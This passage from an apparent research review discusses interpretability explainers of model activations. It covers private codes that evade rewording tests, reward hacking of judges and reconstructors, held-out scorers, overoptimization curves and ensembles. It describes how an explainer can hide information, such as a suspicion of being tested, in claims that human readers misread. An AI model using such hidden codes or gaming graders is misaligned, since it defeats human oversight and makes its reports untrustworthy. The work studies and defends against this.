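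Most of the improvement in German didn't depend on this drift. Training only the second model, so that the English couldn't change, raised the German score to 22.4. A reward for fluent English repaired much of the damage, but a few words still changed meaning. Lee and colleagues saw no such cases once they also rewarded English that matched a picture of the scene.

A code can consist entirely of true statements. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) trained a speaker to describe one of two cartoon scenes so that a listener could pick the right one. In one experiment, the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the right scene, so every message was accurate and in good English. In one test game it chose "Mike has a hat". This was true of both scenes, so a human could only guess, but the listener trained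 with the speaker picked the right one. The researchers suggest that the pair had attached an extra meaning to the sentence, such as "the hat is yellow" or "the image is darker".

They repeated this experiment while letting training change more of the two models.

| Parts that training could change | Success with the trained listener | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| The choice of caption | 88% | 92% |
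| Also the speaker's image network | 92% | 90% |
| Also the listener's image network | 96% | 88% |

The drop for people is small, but the training reward rises. In an NLA, training can change both models.

New test examples wouldn't necessarily expose a code like this. In *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* (2021), speakers with a large vocabulary still succeeded in new games with the listener they had trained with, but did worse with a listener trained separately. So a good FVE on new text is no evidence against a code if it was measured with the original reconstructor.

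But some mutual adaptation is useful. *Emergent Communication* (2022) split the training loss into two parts, one for how much information the messages carried and one for how well the speaker and listener had adapted to each other. The second part overfitted badly, improving on the training data while getting worse on test data. Yet giving it less weight produced a language that generalized less well.

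### Stories with known contents

These studies could compare each message with a picture or a reference translation. To study codes in NLAs, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* used artificial stories, which made it possible to know exactly what an activation could contain. Each story filled five slots in a fixed template, with 20 possible names, 12 places, 12 objects, 8 activities and 8 endings. The researcher always took the activation at the same point in the story:

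- The name came before this point and again after it, so the target model had to remember it.
- The place and the object came only before it, so the model might no longer represent them clearly.
- The activity and the ending came only after it, so the activation couldn't contain them.

A second set of stories, about a marketplace, had slots for the customer, shop, item, payment and outcome. It used two templates, and the position of the activation varied.

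The target models were small, with eight layers, and were trained only on such stories. The verbalizer and the reconstructor were language models with half a billion parameters. Their warm start used descriptions of complete stories, which taught the verbalizer to fill in every slot, including the two it couldn't know. Training then alternated between updating the reconstructor and fine-tuning the verbalizer on explanations that earned high rewards. This method differs from GRPO, but it used the same kind of reconstruction score as the reward.

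In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later juggles and finds a bead. According to the explanation, she is at the market with a mirror, and later paints and finds a shell. The reconstruction still had an r of 0.94, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last column shows how much r fell when the researcher replaced one word with another of the same kind. A word counts as grounded if replacing it lowered r by more than 0.05.

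| Slot | Story | Explanation | Drop in r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

The only true claim has almost no effect on the reconstruction, while three of the false ones clearly affect it. The largest drop comes from "paint", although the story hadn't yet reached the activity when the researcher recorded the activation.

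Codes appeared in all five runs with standard training, three with the first set of stories and two with the marketplace. The researcher identified them by comparing how often claims were grounded with how often they were true, and found gaps of 0.30 to 0.80. The gap is the minimum share of claims that are both grounded and false. For example, if 85% of the claims in a slot are grounded and only 15% are true, at least 70% must be grounded and false. The average r in these runs was still between 0.71 and 0.86, so the codes were not apparent from the score.

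One of the marketplace codes used a slot that came after the activation. The verbalizer couldn't know the right word but had to write one, choosing from six possible payments and ten possible outcomes. With six words, a verbalizer can sort activations into six groups, and the reconstructor can learn what each group has in common. The reconstructor then gets information about the activation from the slot, while a human reading the same word gets false information about the payment.

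The verbalizers also left a lot of information unstated, which a code could then carry, as in the example with Anna. For some marketplace slots, a linear probe recovered the right word from the activation 55% to 72% of the time, but the explanations contained it only 15% to 26% of the time. No codes appeared in the five matching runs where the target model's training had kept the contents of slots easy to read.

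### Switching to an independent reconstructor

A claim can be grounded and false without being a private code. For example, naming the wrong Joseon king helps the reconstruction because any informed reader could tell from the name that the text involves a Joseon king. To distinguish such errors from a private code, the researcher trained an independent reconstructor that had never received the verbalizer's explanations, then repeated the word replacements.

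The share of claims in the coded slots that were grounded fell from 53–89% with the original reconstructor to 8–23% with the independent one. True claims that were grounded with the original reconstructor generally stayed grounded with the independent one. The overall r was also 0.17 to 0.38 lower with the independent reconstructor.

The results fit what we would expect if the independent reconstructor were good but had never trained with this verbalizer. In the sales example, such a reconstructor would respond normally to "the item was red" but would not have learned to connect "the buyer was Anna" with a color. A weak reconstructor would respond less to both statements, because it would respond less to true claims as well.

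The independent reconstructor seems unlikely to have been weak only in the coded slots, because independent reconstructors responded fully to correct words in such slots when the target model had kept the content readable. The possibility remains because the verbalizer made most of its true claims in other slots. The researcher also trained an independent reconstructor on descriptions with different phrasing and slot order. The results changed by no more than about 0.05, so they didn't depend on the sentence template.

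The evidence from a more realistic model is weaker. The researcher trained an NLA on Pythia-160M, a small language model pretrained on ordinary text, and checked whether the words in its explanations occurred in the last 64 tokens. Only 6% did, while 48% were grounded at a threshold of 0.02 and only 15% at a threshold of 0.10. The NLA performed poorly, with an average r of 0.19. The check also used only the reconstructor trained with the verbalizer, so some of the false words may have helped through their ordinary meanings.

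The artificial stories show that standard reconstruction training can produce private codes without any reward for secrecy, but not how common such codes are in large NLAs. Codes were unusually easy to form in the stories because each slot had a short list of words and the verbalizer had to fill slots it had no information about. NLAs for real models can write about anything, but they also tend to supply specific details that the activation may not contain.

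### What happened in large NLAs

Some early runs by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues produced garbled text that was an obvious private code. FVE kept rising, so the reconstructor was recovering information from text that no person could interpret. This is not very surprising without a warm start, because a reconstructor can learn to decode the verbalizer's initial nonsense if that nonsense varies with the activation. Once it has, training puts little pressure on the verbalizer to switch to English.

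The warm start avoids this by giving both models a shared starting point in ordinary English. To check whether a less obvious code had developed later, the researchers took explanations from different stages of training and paraphrased them, translated them into French or reordered their bullet points. Each change lowered FVE only slightly. If the verbalizer were gradually moving information into its exact wording, these drops should have grown as training continued, but they didn't.

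Cutting each explanation to two or three sentences lowered FVE substantially, and so did removing contradictions. These losses may have grown late in training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't consider this clear evidence of a code, because both rewrites delete information. That is fair, but it doesn't explain how the deleted text raised FVE. Several contradictory guesses about a name might convey useful uncertainty to any reader, or they might form a pattern that only the reconstructor can use.

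Denamganaï found a similarly small effect of rewording in one released NLA. When a language model not involved in the training reworded the explanations without changing their meaning, the loss was only 2.1% of the loss from using an explanation of a different activation. In the audit from *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, paraphrasing lowered r by 11%, which could come from a slight dependence on wording or from paraphrases that lost some of the meaning.

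### What rewriting can't detect

These tests are good evidence against codes that depend on punctuation, spelling, sentence order or choice of synonyms. Paraphrasing disrupts such a code much as JPEG compression disrupted the hidden patterns in the maps. Translation into French also removes anything specific to English words, such as their first letters.

But a good paraphrase keeps the claims, so a code made of claims can survive it. "The buyer was Anna" might become "Anna made the purchase" or "l'acheteuse était Anna", and a reconstructor that connects Anna with red could still recover the color. The codes in the artificial stories would probably survive too, because a faithful paraphrase would keep the market, the mirror and the painting.

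A verbalizer can also encode information in its choice of topics. Suppose it mentions a document's date mostly when the target model suspects a test. The reconstructor would learn to add a suspicion of being tested to its reconstruction whenever the explanation mentioned a date, but a human reader would learn only the date. This code would survive any faithful paraphrase or translation, and checking the explanation against the source text wouldn't expose it, because the date could be correct every time.

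Nobody has demonstrated a code of this kind in a large NLA. The closest case is the NLA that started from false descriptions. The information in its false claims wasn't necessarily private, because a reader who knew the details were invented could still have guessed much of the general topic.

There is also some evidence against extensive codes. The claim-flip audit of the Qwen NLA found few specific claims that mattered individually to the reconstruction, though it could have missed a code spread redundantly over several claims. In the study by Lek and colleagues, a judge that had never trained with the verbalizers got more information about each text from their explanations as training progressed, so at least part of what the verbalizers learned to convey was in language an outside reader could use. The reconstructor may have been getting additional information from the same explanations,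 which the judge's results couldn't reveal.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that with enough optimization, NLA training would probably end in steganography, although they haven't seen this in their runs since adding the warm start. Their rewriting tests would probably detect a return to garbled text. The tests would be much less likely to detect a gradual change in the names, details or topics the verbalizer chooses, because rewriting would preserve those choices.

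## Checking with scorers that training never used

The rewriting tests on large NLAs scored explanations with the reconstructor from training. Researchers use a held-out scorer only to check explanations, not to train the explainer or choose which version of it to keep. Such a scorer is more likely to expose a habit that the training reconstructor has learned to reward.

### Setting up the check

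Researchers should fix the training scorer and the held-out scorers before training starts, so that nobody can drop a held-out scorer later because its results are disappointing. The held-out scorers should work differently from the training scorer. If the reward is reconstruction, a judge can check claims against the source text, and questions like those by Lek and colleagues, about pairs of similar texts, can test whether the explanations still distinguish the two. An independent reconstructor can expose a private code, but it will probably miss a wrong name, as the original does. If the reward is a judge's grade, a simulator can catch a drift towards vague claims.

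At regular intervals, the explainer describes the same set of activations that training never uses, and researchers run all the scorers on the descriptions. The scores are on different scales, so the size of the gap between them means little. Researchers instead look for a point after which the training score keeps rising while a held-out score levels off or falls.

Such a point shows people where to start reading explanations, but it doesn't prove reward hacking, because a different kind of scorer also measures something different. In the runs by Bazzani and Mossing, for example, some test results improved while others got worse under the same rising reward. People should read explanations from before and after the point without knowing which is which. A random sample gives a fair estimate of the error rate, and a separate sample of the highest-scoring explanations shows what training is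 reinforcing.

Small samples give imprecise estimates. Suppose the share of unsupported claims rises from 73% to 84%. If people check 100 claims from each stage, the standard error of the difference is almost 6 percentage points, so they could barely distinguish the rise from chance. With 400 claims from each stage, it is about 3 points. Claims in the same explanation also tend to be right or wrong together, so the samples need to be even larger.

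The checks also have to continue long enough. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty graders, describes an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in judges. Training exploited six of them, but only after 68 to 478 steps. An auditing agent with no information about the judge flagged all six hacked runs, so some of the reading can probably be automated.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a similar design for ordinary answers. One judge graded each answer against a rubric to set the reward. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then regraded the answers against the same rubric, giving credit for a criterion only when all three agreed. Since only the graders differed, a gap between the two scores points to errors by the training judge.

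But a panel can't detect flaws in the rubric itself. *Checking the Checkers* reports that under a weak medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that were credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65% during training. A strong judge showed no such trend, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

### How a held-out scorer leaks

A held-out scorer leaks when optimizing the training score also raises the held-out score without improving the explanations, usually because both scorers share a flaw. Suppose the training score is the sum of three independent, normally distributed parts with equal variance: real quality, a flaw it shares with the held-out scorer, and a flaw of its own. Explanations that score 3 points above average will then, on average, be 1 point above average in each part. The held-out score includes the first two parts, so it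 rises by 2 points on average, only 1 of which comes from real quality.

In this example, the gap between the scores at least gives a warning. If the training scorer had only the shared flaw, both scores would rise by 2 points while quality rose by only 1, and comparing the scores would not reveal the problem.

Two scorers can share a flaw because they use the same pretrained encoder, were trained on the same labels, or follow the same instructions. Pombal and colleagues found strong distortion even in translation metrics that nobody had optimized directly, so they question the common practice of evaluating with a different but related metric. Their proposed correction, MintAdjust, ranked translations and systems more accurately than the best existing metrics for most of the language pairs they tested.

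It is hard to separate the scorers used for evaluation completely from those used for training or selection. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* reserves a metric that works without reference translations for choosing outputs, and evaluates them with metrics that use references. The methods differ, but one of the evaluation metrics, XCOMET, comes from the same family as the selection metric.

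Using a held-out scorer to choose a checkpoint (a saved version of the explainer) can inflate the reported score, even if that scorer has nothing in common with the one used in training. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good, and the held-out scorer's error on each has a standard deviation of 0.02. The checkpoint with the highest held-out score will look, on average, about 0.037 better than it is. If the scorer also has a systematic bias, the choice favors the checkpoint whose score that bias raises most. Choosing the checkpoint with one scorer and reporting results from another avoids this problem.

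Controls can also leak information. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Hiskias Dingeto tested linear probes on activations meant to come from a different document, expecting chance accuracy. The control used the next row of the dataset, which was often another position in the same document, so the probes scored 16.3%, above chance. When the control used a row half the dataset away instead, accuracy fell to chance.

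### Overoptimization curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the standard description of how scores diverge under optimization. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they treated the output of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true score and called it the gold score. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. Then they optimized a language model against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

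They measured the amount of optimization by a distance d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original. They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. The other method was reinforcement learning. The gold score, set to 0 for the original model, followed these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

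The coefficient α reflects how much the gold score gains from a little optimization, and β reflects how quickly further optimization starts to lower it. Their values differ between the two methods. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, it peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and returns to zero when d = 5.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so each distance corresponds to a number of answers.

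| d | Answers to choose from (n) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.80 |
| 2 | about 150 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | about 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0.80 |
| 5 | about 200 billion | 0 |

In this example, choosing from six answers brings almost two-thirds of the maximum gain. Nobody would sample enough answers to lose the whole gain, but reinforcement learning can optimize the score far enough to lose it.

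Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n curve after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a lower β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. A KL penalty stopped the model earlier on the curve but didn't improve the curve, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

They also explain why the gold score falls instead of leveling off. If a proxy's errors were only well-behaved random noise, some of the optimization would go toward fitting the noise, but the gold score would still rise with the proxy score. The gold score falls only if the proxy incorrectly scores outputs unlike those it was trained on. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the proxy's training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

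For an explainer, a flat held-out score could therefore mean that the remaining gains in the training score are mostly noise. A falling held-out score suggests that the training scorer has become misleading for the explanations now being produced. The numbers in the curves don't carry over to explainers. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so no value of d is a safe stopping point in general. The curves also describe a fixed proxy, whereas an NLA's reconstructor keeps learning.

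### What later studies confirm and revise

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train directly on preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods when GPT-4's preferences were the gold score. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of data behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If a proxy has learned from M comparisons and the KL divergence may not exceed K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

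√min(K, log M)

The early part of this is Gao's square-root rise. Once K exceeds log M, the data can't support any further gain, and more optimization may do harm. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the ceiling on the gain by only about 40%. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion.

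*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports a more troubling result for anyone choosing a scorer. The researchers trained models to write stories, using language-model judges to pick the better of two drafts. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict and others answered immediately. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed more often with a gold judge on a fixed set of human-written stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the model trained with the judge that answered immediately reached a higher peak gold rating.

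In one run with a reasoning judge, the writer's gold rating rose to 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. That was lower than the 542 of a writer whose judge was of the same kind but had not been trained to judge stories. Even high accuracy on a fixed set of explanations therefore can't establish that a scorer is safe to train against.

The gold judge in this study could share flaws with the judges that came out ahead. All the judges came from the Qwen3 family, the trained ones had learned from the gold judge's labels, and the gold judge was itself a model that answered immediately. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive overall. In another experiment that *Checking the Checkers* describes, training against reasoning judges produced outputs that fooled the gold judge as well, with a win rate of 89.6% on a creative writing benchmark.

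### An attempt to reward grounding

Dingeto's work on the released Qwen NLA includes a good example of a held-out check working. The flip audit had found that the reconstruction depended on only about 2% of the specific claims. To fix this, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* tried rewarding the verbalizer for grounded text, with grounding scored clause by clause. Dingeto trained one version with rejection sampling, which fine-tunes a model on its own highest-scoring outputs, and another with GRPO.

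Both versions raised the reward, but the results of the flip audit, which training hadn't used, barely changed. The table shows the share of specific claims that counted as grounded, depending on how large a drop in reconstruction the audit required.

| Required drop | Original NLA | Rejection sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.2% | 4.6% | 4.2% |
| 0.05 | 2.1% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| 0.10 | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

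All the differences are within the margin of error. Text statistics indicated that the verbalizers had raised the reward by merging and repackaging sentences.

Suppose, for example, that an explanation has four clauses: "It is a Joseon chronicle. The minister is Kim. The year is 1520. The city is Busan." Only the first affects the reconstruction, so 25% of the clauses are grounded. If the verbalizer instead writes "a Joseon chronicle about minister Kim in Busan in 1520", that counts as one grounded clause, and the share rises to 100%. The reconstruction still doesn't depend on the minister, the year or the city.

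The verbalizer controlled the unit that the reward counted. The audit was harder to satisfy by controlling that unit because it flipped individual claims, wherever they stood in a sentence. It wasn't fully independent, since it also relied on reconstruction. It rules out a large improvement but could have missed a gain of half a percentage point.

Dingeto also tried selection without any training. A judge picked the most truthful of five explanations, and a different judge evaluated the choice. The share of false claims fell only from 74.7% to 68.8%, apparently because the verbalizer rarely writes a truthful explanation to choose from. GRPO has the same limit. The reconstruction score isn't a reliable way to catch false statements either, because editing the text to maximize the score can hide most of the penalty for a false statement.

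### Readers without the activation

Even a high score from an independent scorer is weak evidence about the target model's internals if a reader without the activation can match it. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, compared two older methods with such a reader. One was the training method from LatentQA. The other, Patchscopes, inserts an activation into a language model that has had no special training and has it complete a prompt about that activation. The questions came from earlier evaluations of such methods and included, for instance, what the currency is in a country mentioned in the text. The baseline was the same language model, given the text and the question but no activations.

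| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA training | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Text only | 64% | 68% |

A tie doesn't prove that the explainer ignored the activations, since it never received the text and had to get the country from somewhere. But it could have recovered the text from the activations and then answered from its own general knowledge. To test whether this was feasible, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, then gave only this imperfect reconstruction to an ordinary Llama model, which also averaged 64%.

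To create cases where the target model had information the explainer lacked, the researchers then fine-tuned target models on biographies of made-up people. When each person's details fitted the associations of their name, the LatentQA explainer named the right country 72% of the time. This fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the details among the people, and to 0% when the countries, foods and games were entirely invented, so the explainer had apparently been inferring the countries from the names.

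The activations may not have held these details in a readable form, so the zero is weaker evidence of failure than it looks. In a related test with at most ten possible answers per question, a linear probe trained on the activations got only 18% to 38% right. The experiments also used small models and mostly short factual questions, and didn't include NLAs. Still, the text-only baseline is easy to run, and any explainer claimed to reveal something hidden should have to beat it.

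### Recovering nearby text

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls the recovery of nearby text "text inversion". Activation Oracles are especially prone to it because most of their training consists of predicting tokens near the activation. If a model has just written about modular arithmetic and the oracle reports that the model is unsure about modular arithmetic, the topic may come from the text and the claim of uncertainty may have no basis.

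The researchers tested released oracles on three tasks where the nearby text couldn't help:

- predicting the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model had written any of it;
- detecting that a model had changed its answer to please the user, when its written reasoning never mentioned the user;
- identifying what confused a model about a logic puzzle with key information missing.

The oracles performed at or near chance on all three. On the arithmetic task, they kept giving the same few numbers whatever the problem. They did better at identifying why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, but when the researchers edited the earlier reasoning, the correct answers mostly repeated nearby keywords.

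Near-chance accuracy can understate what an oracle detects. An oracle that answers "no" to almost everything gets half of a balanced set right, even if it consistently gives "yes" a somewhat higher probability when that is the correct answer. The oracles also detected some things that weren't in the text, such as a slight artificial change to the activations that hadn't yet affected what the model wrote. The researchers think the limitations look fixable. They recommend that future evaluations include tasks that rule out text inversion and a run in which the oracle receives no activations.

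NLAs need the same controls, because their reward depends heavily on describing the end of the passage, which encourages text inversion. A judge with access to the source text would count an accurate quotation as a true claim, so its scores would rise along with the reward.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

A more demanding test is whether an explanation helps to predict what the target model would do if its prompt were different. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built such a test from mistakes and oddities that models produced on their own. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was explaining code containing a function with parameters called "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 attempts, it misstated the range of numbers the function returns. After an agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake once in 30 attempts, so it had evidently been relying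 on the names rather than the arithmetic.

Each test item is a claim that a particular edit to the prompt changes how often a particular behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues kept only clear cases, where the measured change was at least 50 points or at most 15. Claude Opus 4.8 then estimated the probability that each claim was true. It always had the transcript, and in some conditions it could also use a tool that reads Gemma's activations.

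The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the results for 1,294 claims, along with those for two other predictors.

| Information | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With Activation Oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
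| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The result was the same for a second target model and with more tool calls per claim.

The tools did affect the predictors' answers. With the NLA, Opus predicted more often that an edit would make no difference. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't. In one case, Gemma looked up a streaming channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned, because the name was the default setting of an unrelated tool. "xqc" is also a famous streamer, and the NLA's explanations, which were about giving examples of famous streamers, led the predictor to the wrong answer.

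The explanations usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behavior, but a judge found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Weaker hints of a causal link were common, but they added almost nothing to what could already be predicted from the transcript.

An explanation can accurately describe an activation and still fail this test if the activation doesn't record what caused what. Nobody knows the best possible score, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment. The test also covers only behavior whose cause can be edited in the prompt, so it can't show, for example, whether the model's unspoken suspicion of being tested affected an answer. Karvonen and colleagues consider failure on the easier cases a bad sign for these harder ones.

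The tools had done well in earlier audits of models with planted secrets. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such secrets are easier to find because they appear in the activations as something foreign to the prompt. With natural behavior, the cause is usually already in the prompt, along with many other possible causes.

NLAs might still be valuable for suggesting explanations that nobody would have thought of. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on four published successes of Anthropic's NLAs, including the unexpected Russian replies and the rabbit couplet. They described each behavior to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, which predate the NLA study, and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the cause the NLA had suggested was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers and may have included hints. An auditor with five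 guesses also still has to find out which one is right.

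## Changing the reward and the training

Held-out scorers can reveal that training has gone wrong, but they don't change what training rewards. One way to change the reward is to replace the single scorer with an ensemble, a group of scorers that all grade the same explanation. If one scorer gives an explanation too high a score, the others may not.

### Three ways to combine scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning k scores, r₁ to r_k, into one reward:

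mean: r̄ = (1/k) Σ rᵢ

minimum: min(r₁, …, r_k)

mean minus a variance penalty: r̄ − λ · (1/k) Σ (rᵢ − r̄)²

The coefficient λ sets how much disagreement between the scorers lowers the reward. In an invented example, three judges grade three explanations of the activation from the Korean passage. One is true, another makes a false claim in a style that only the first judge overrates, and the last makes only vague claims, which all three judges overrate. The table uses λ = 1.

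| Explanation | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.70, 0.68, 0.72 | 0.700 | 0.68 | 0.700 |
| Exploits one judge | 0.99, 0.60, 0.58 | 0.723 | 0.58 | 0.688 |
| Exploits a shared blind spot | 0.85, 0.84, 0.86 | 0.850 | 0.84 | 0.850 |

The mean ranks the explanation that exploits one judge above the true one, because its 0.99 outweighs its two low grades. The minimum reverses that order, as does the variance penalty if λ is above about 0.66. The vague explanation scores highest under all three rules, and if these three explanations made up a GRPO group, the true one would get a negative advantage under each rule.

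A drawback of taking the minimum is that the harshest scorer alone determines the reward. If one scorer were a judge that checks claims against the prompt, it could by itself suppress claims like the references to Russian in the language-switching case.

Taking the minimum also requires scores on a common scale. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) notes that a reward model trained on comparisons learns only which of two answers is better, so all its scores for a given prompt may be shifted by any constant. If the first judge in the table gave every explanation 0.30 less, the ranking by mean would stay the same. But the minimums would become 0.40, 0.58 and 0.55, and the explanation that exploits the first judge would rank first. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a term to the reward models' training objective that pulls the scores in each pair towards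 a sum of zero.

### What ensembles have prevented

Coste and colleagues used the same kind of setup as Gao and colleagues, treating a large reward model's score as the true score. Their ensembles had five small reward models, which started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same data with different random seeds. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, the true score never fell if they used the minimum of the five scores or penalized variance among them. It did fall if they used the mean and a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Final scores were up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model, or up to about 75% higher with the wrong labels. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it without a KL penalty.

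Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human preferences and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch, differing only in random seed, then fine-tuned each version five times. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data, but they disagreed about outputs that optimization had selected, especially when they came from different pretrained versions.

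Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members had different pretraining. When such an ensemble picked the best of many summaries, its choice beat the unoptimized model's summary 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and an average of 85.3% for single reward models. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data judged the summaries, so all three figures may be too high. Taking the minimum of the members' scores generally did worse than other ways of combining them, unlike in the study by Coste and colleagues.

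Even the more diverse ensembles rewarded some bad habits:

- A chat assistant trained on them wrote about half its answers as lists, compared with 8% in the preference data.
- A summarizer trained for general quality doubled the length of its summaries and copied more from the source.
- A summarizer trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers.

Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensemble members tend to disagree about borderline cases but can all make the same mistake on text far from their training data. The missing numbers are the closest parallel to explanations of activations, because training against a panel of judges that checks each claim against the source text would probably lead an explainer to leave out anything specific enough to be wrong.

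These were small models, but the problem has persisted. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on school math problems. The reward was the log-probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" when asked if the solution was correct. When the model was its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, then dropped sharply late in training while the reward kept rising. The late solutions contained empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion".

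They then averaged the log-probabilities from four evaluators, each from a different model family. A single low probability lowers this average considerably, because the logarithm of a 1% probability of "Yes" is −4.6. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the model found stock phrases that most of the evaluators accepted.

Giving the evaluator a small number of correct answers worked better. Accuracy stayed stable when the evaluator had them for 10% of the problems and fell only slightly when it had them for 1%. This probably works because the model can't distinguish the problems with known answers from the rest, so an empty assurance always risks a large penalty. An explainer's training could similarly mix in activations with planted contents, like those used in LatentQA. The planted activations would have to look like ordinary ones, or the explainer could learn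 to be accurate only on the planted ones.

### Errors that all the scorers share

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much an ensemble can help. Suppose J scorers each make errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between the errors of two scorers is ρ. The error of their mean then has the variance

σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

This is the same variance that a smaller number of fully independent scorers would give:

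J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between judges is 0.5, five judges are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones and a hundred are equivalent to 1.98, and adding more never raises the figure above two.

Optimization makes the remaining error matter more. If an explainer writes K explanations and training favors the one with the highest mean score across judges, that score will tend to overstate the explanation's real quality. When the mean's errors are normally distributed with mean zero and variance v, the overstatement is at most √(2v ln K) on average. With K = 16 and a standard deviation of 0.1 for each judge's error, the limit is 0.24 for one judge, 0.18 for five judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 0.11 for five independent judges.

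Afrin and Shihab also prove that no one can detect a shared error from the scores alone. The vague explanation in the table scored about 0.85 with every judge. Its real quality could be 0.85, or it could be 0.50 with every judge 0.35 too high, and the scores would be identical. A variance penalty can't help, because it penalizes only disagreement. Detecting the error requires an outside measurement, such as a human check, and that measurement's own errors will look like errors shared by all the judges. Comparing two outside measurements with unrelated errors solves this problem.

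No published run appears to have trained an explainer of activations on an ensemble. Pres and colleagues came closest. They used eight jurors for explanations of behavior, but the jurors were copies of one model and probably shared many errors.

For activations, the most promising ensemble would combine scorers of different kinds. A judge that sees the source text can catch a wrong name that barely affects the reconstruction, and a reconstructor gives little reward to vague claims that a judge accepts. Both could still overrate an accurate but irrelevant quotation from the source text. Lek and colleagues also warn that rewarding support in the source text would bias explanations away from information found only in the activation.

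### Restraining the optimization

Researchers can also keep the scorer and limit how far the explainer goes in exploiting it. A KL penalty does this by making changes from an earlier version costly. If training maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, the ideal result multiplies each explanation's original probability by a factor proportional to

exp(reward / β)

Suppose a false explanation scores 0.85, a true one scores 0.70, and both start out equally likely. With a penalty weight β of 0.01, training makes the false one about 3 million times as likely as the true one, compared with only about twice as likely when β is 0.2. But if the scores were swapped, the stronger penalty would limit the true explanation's advantage just as much.

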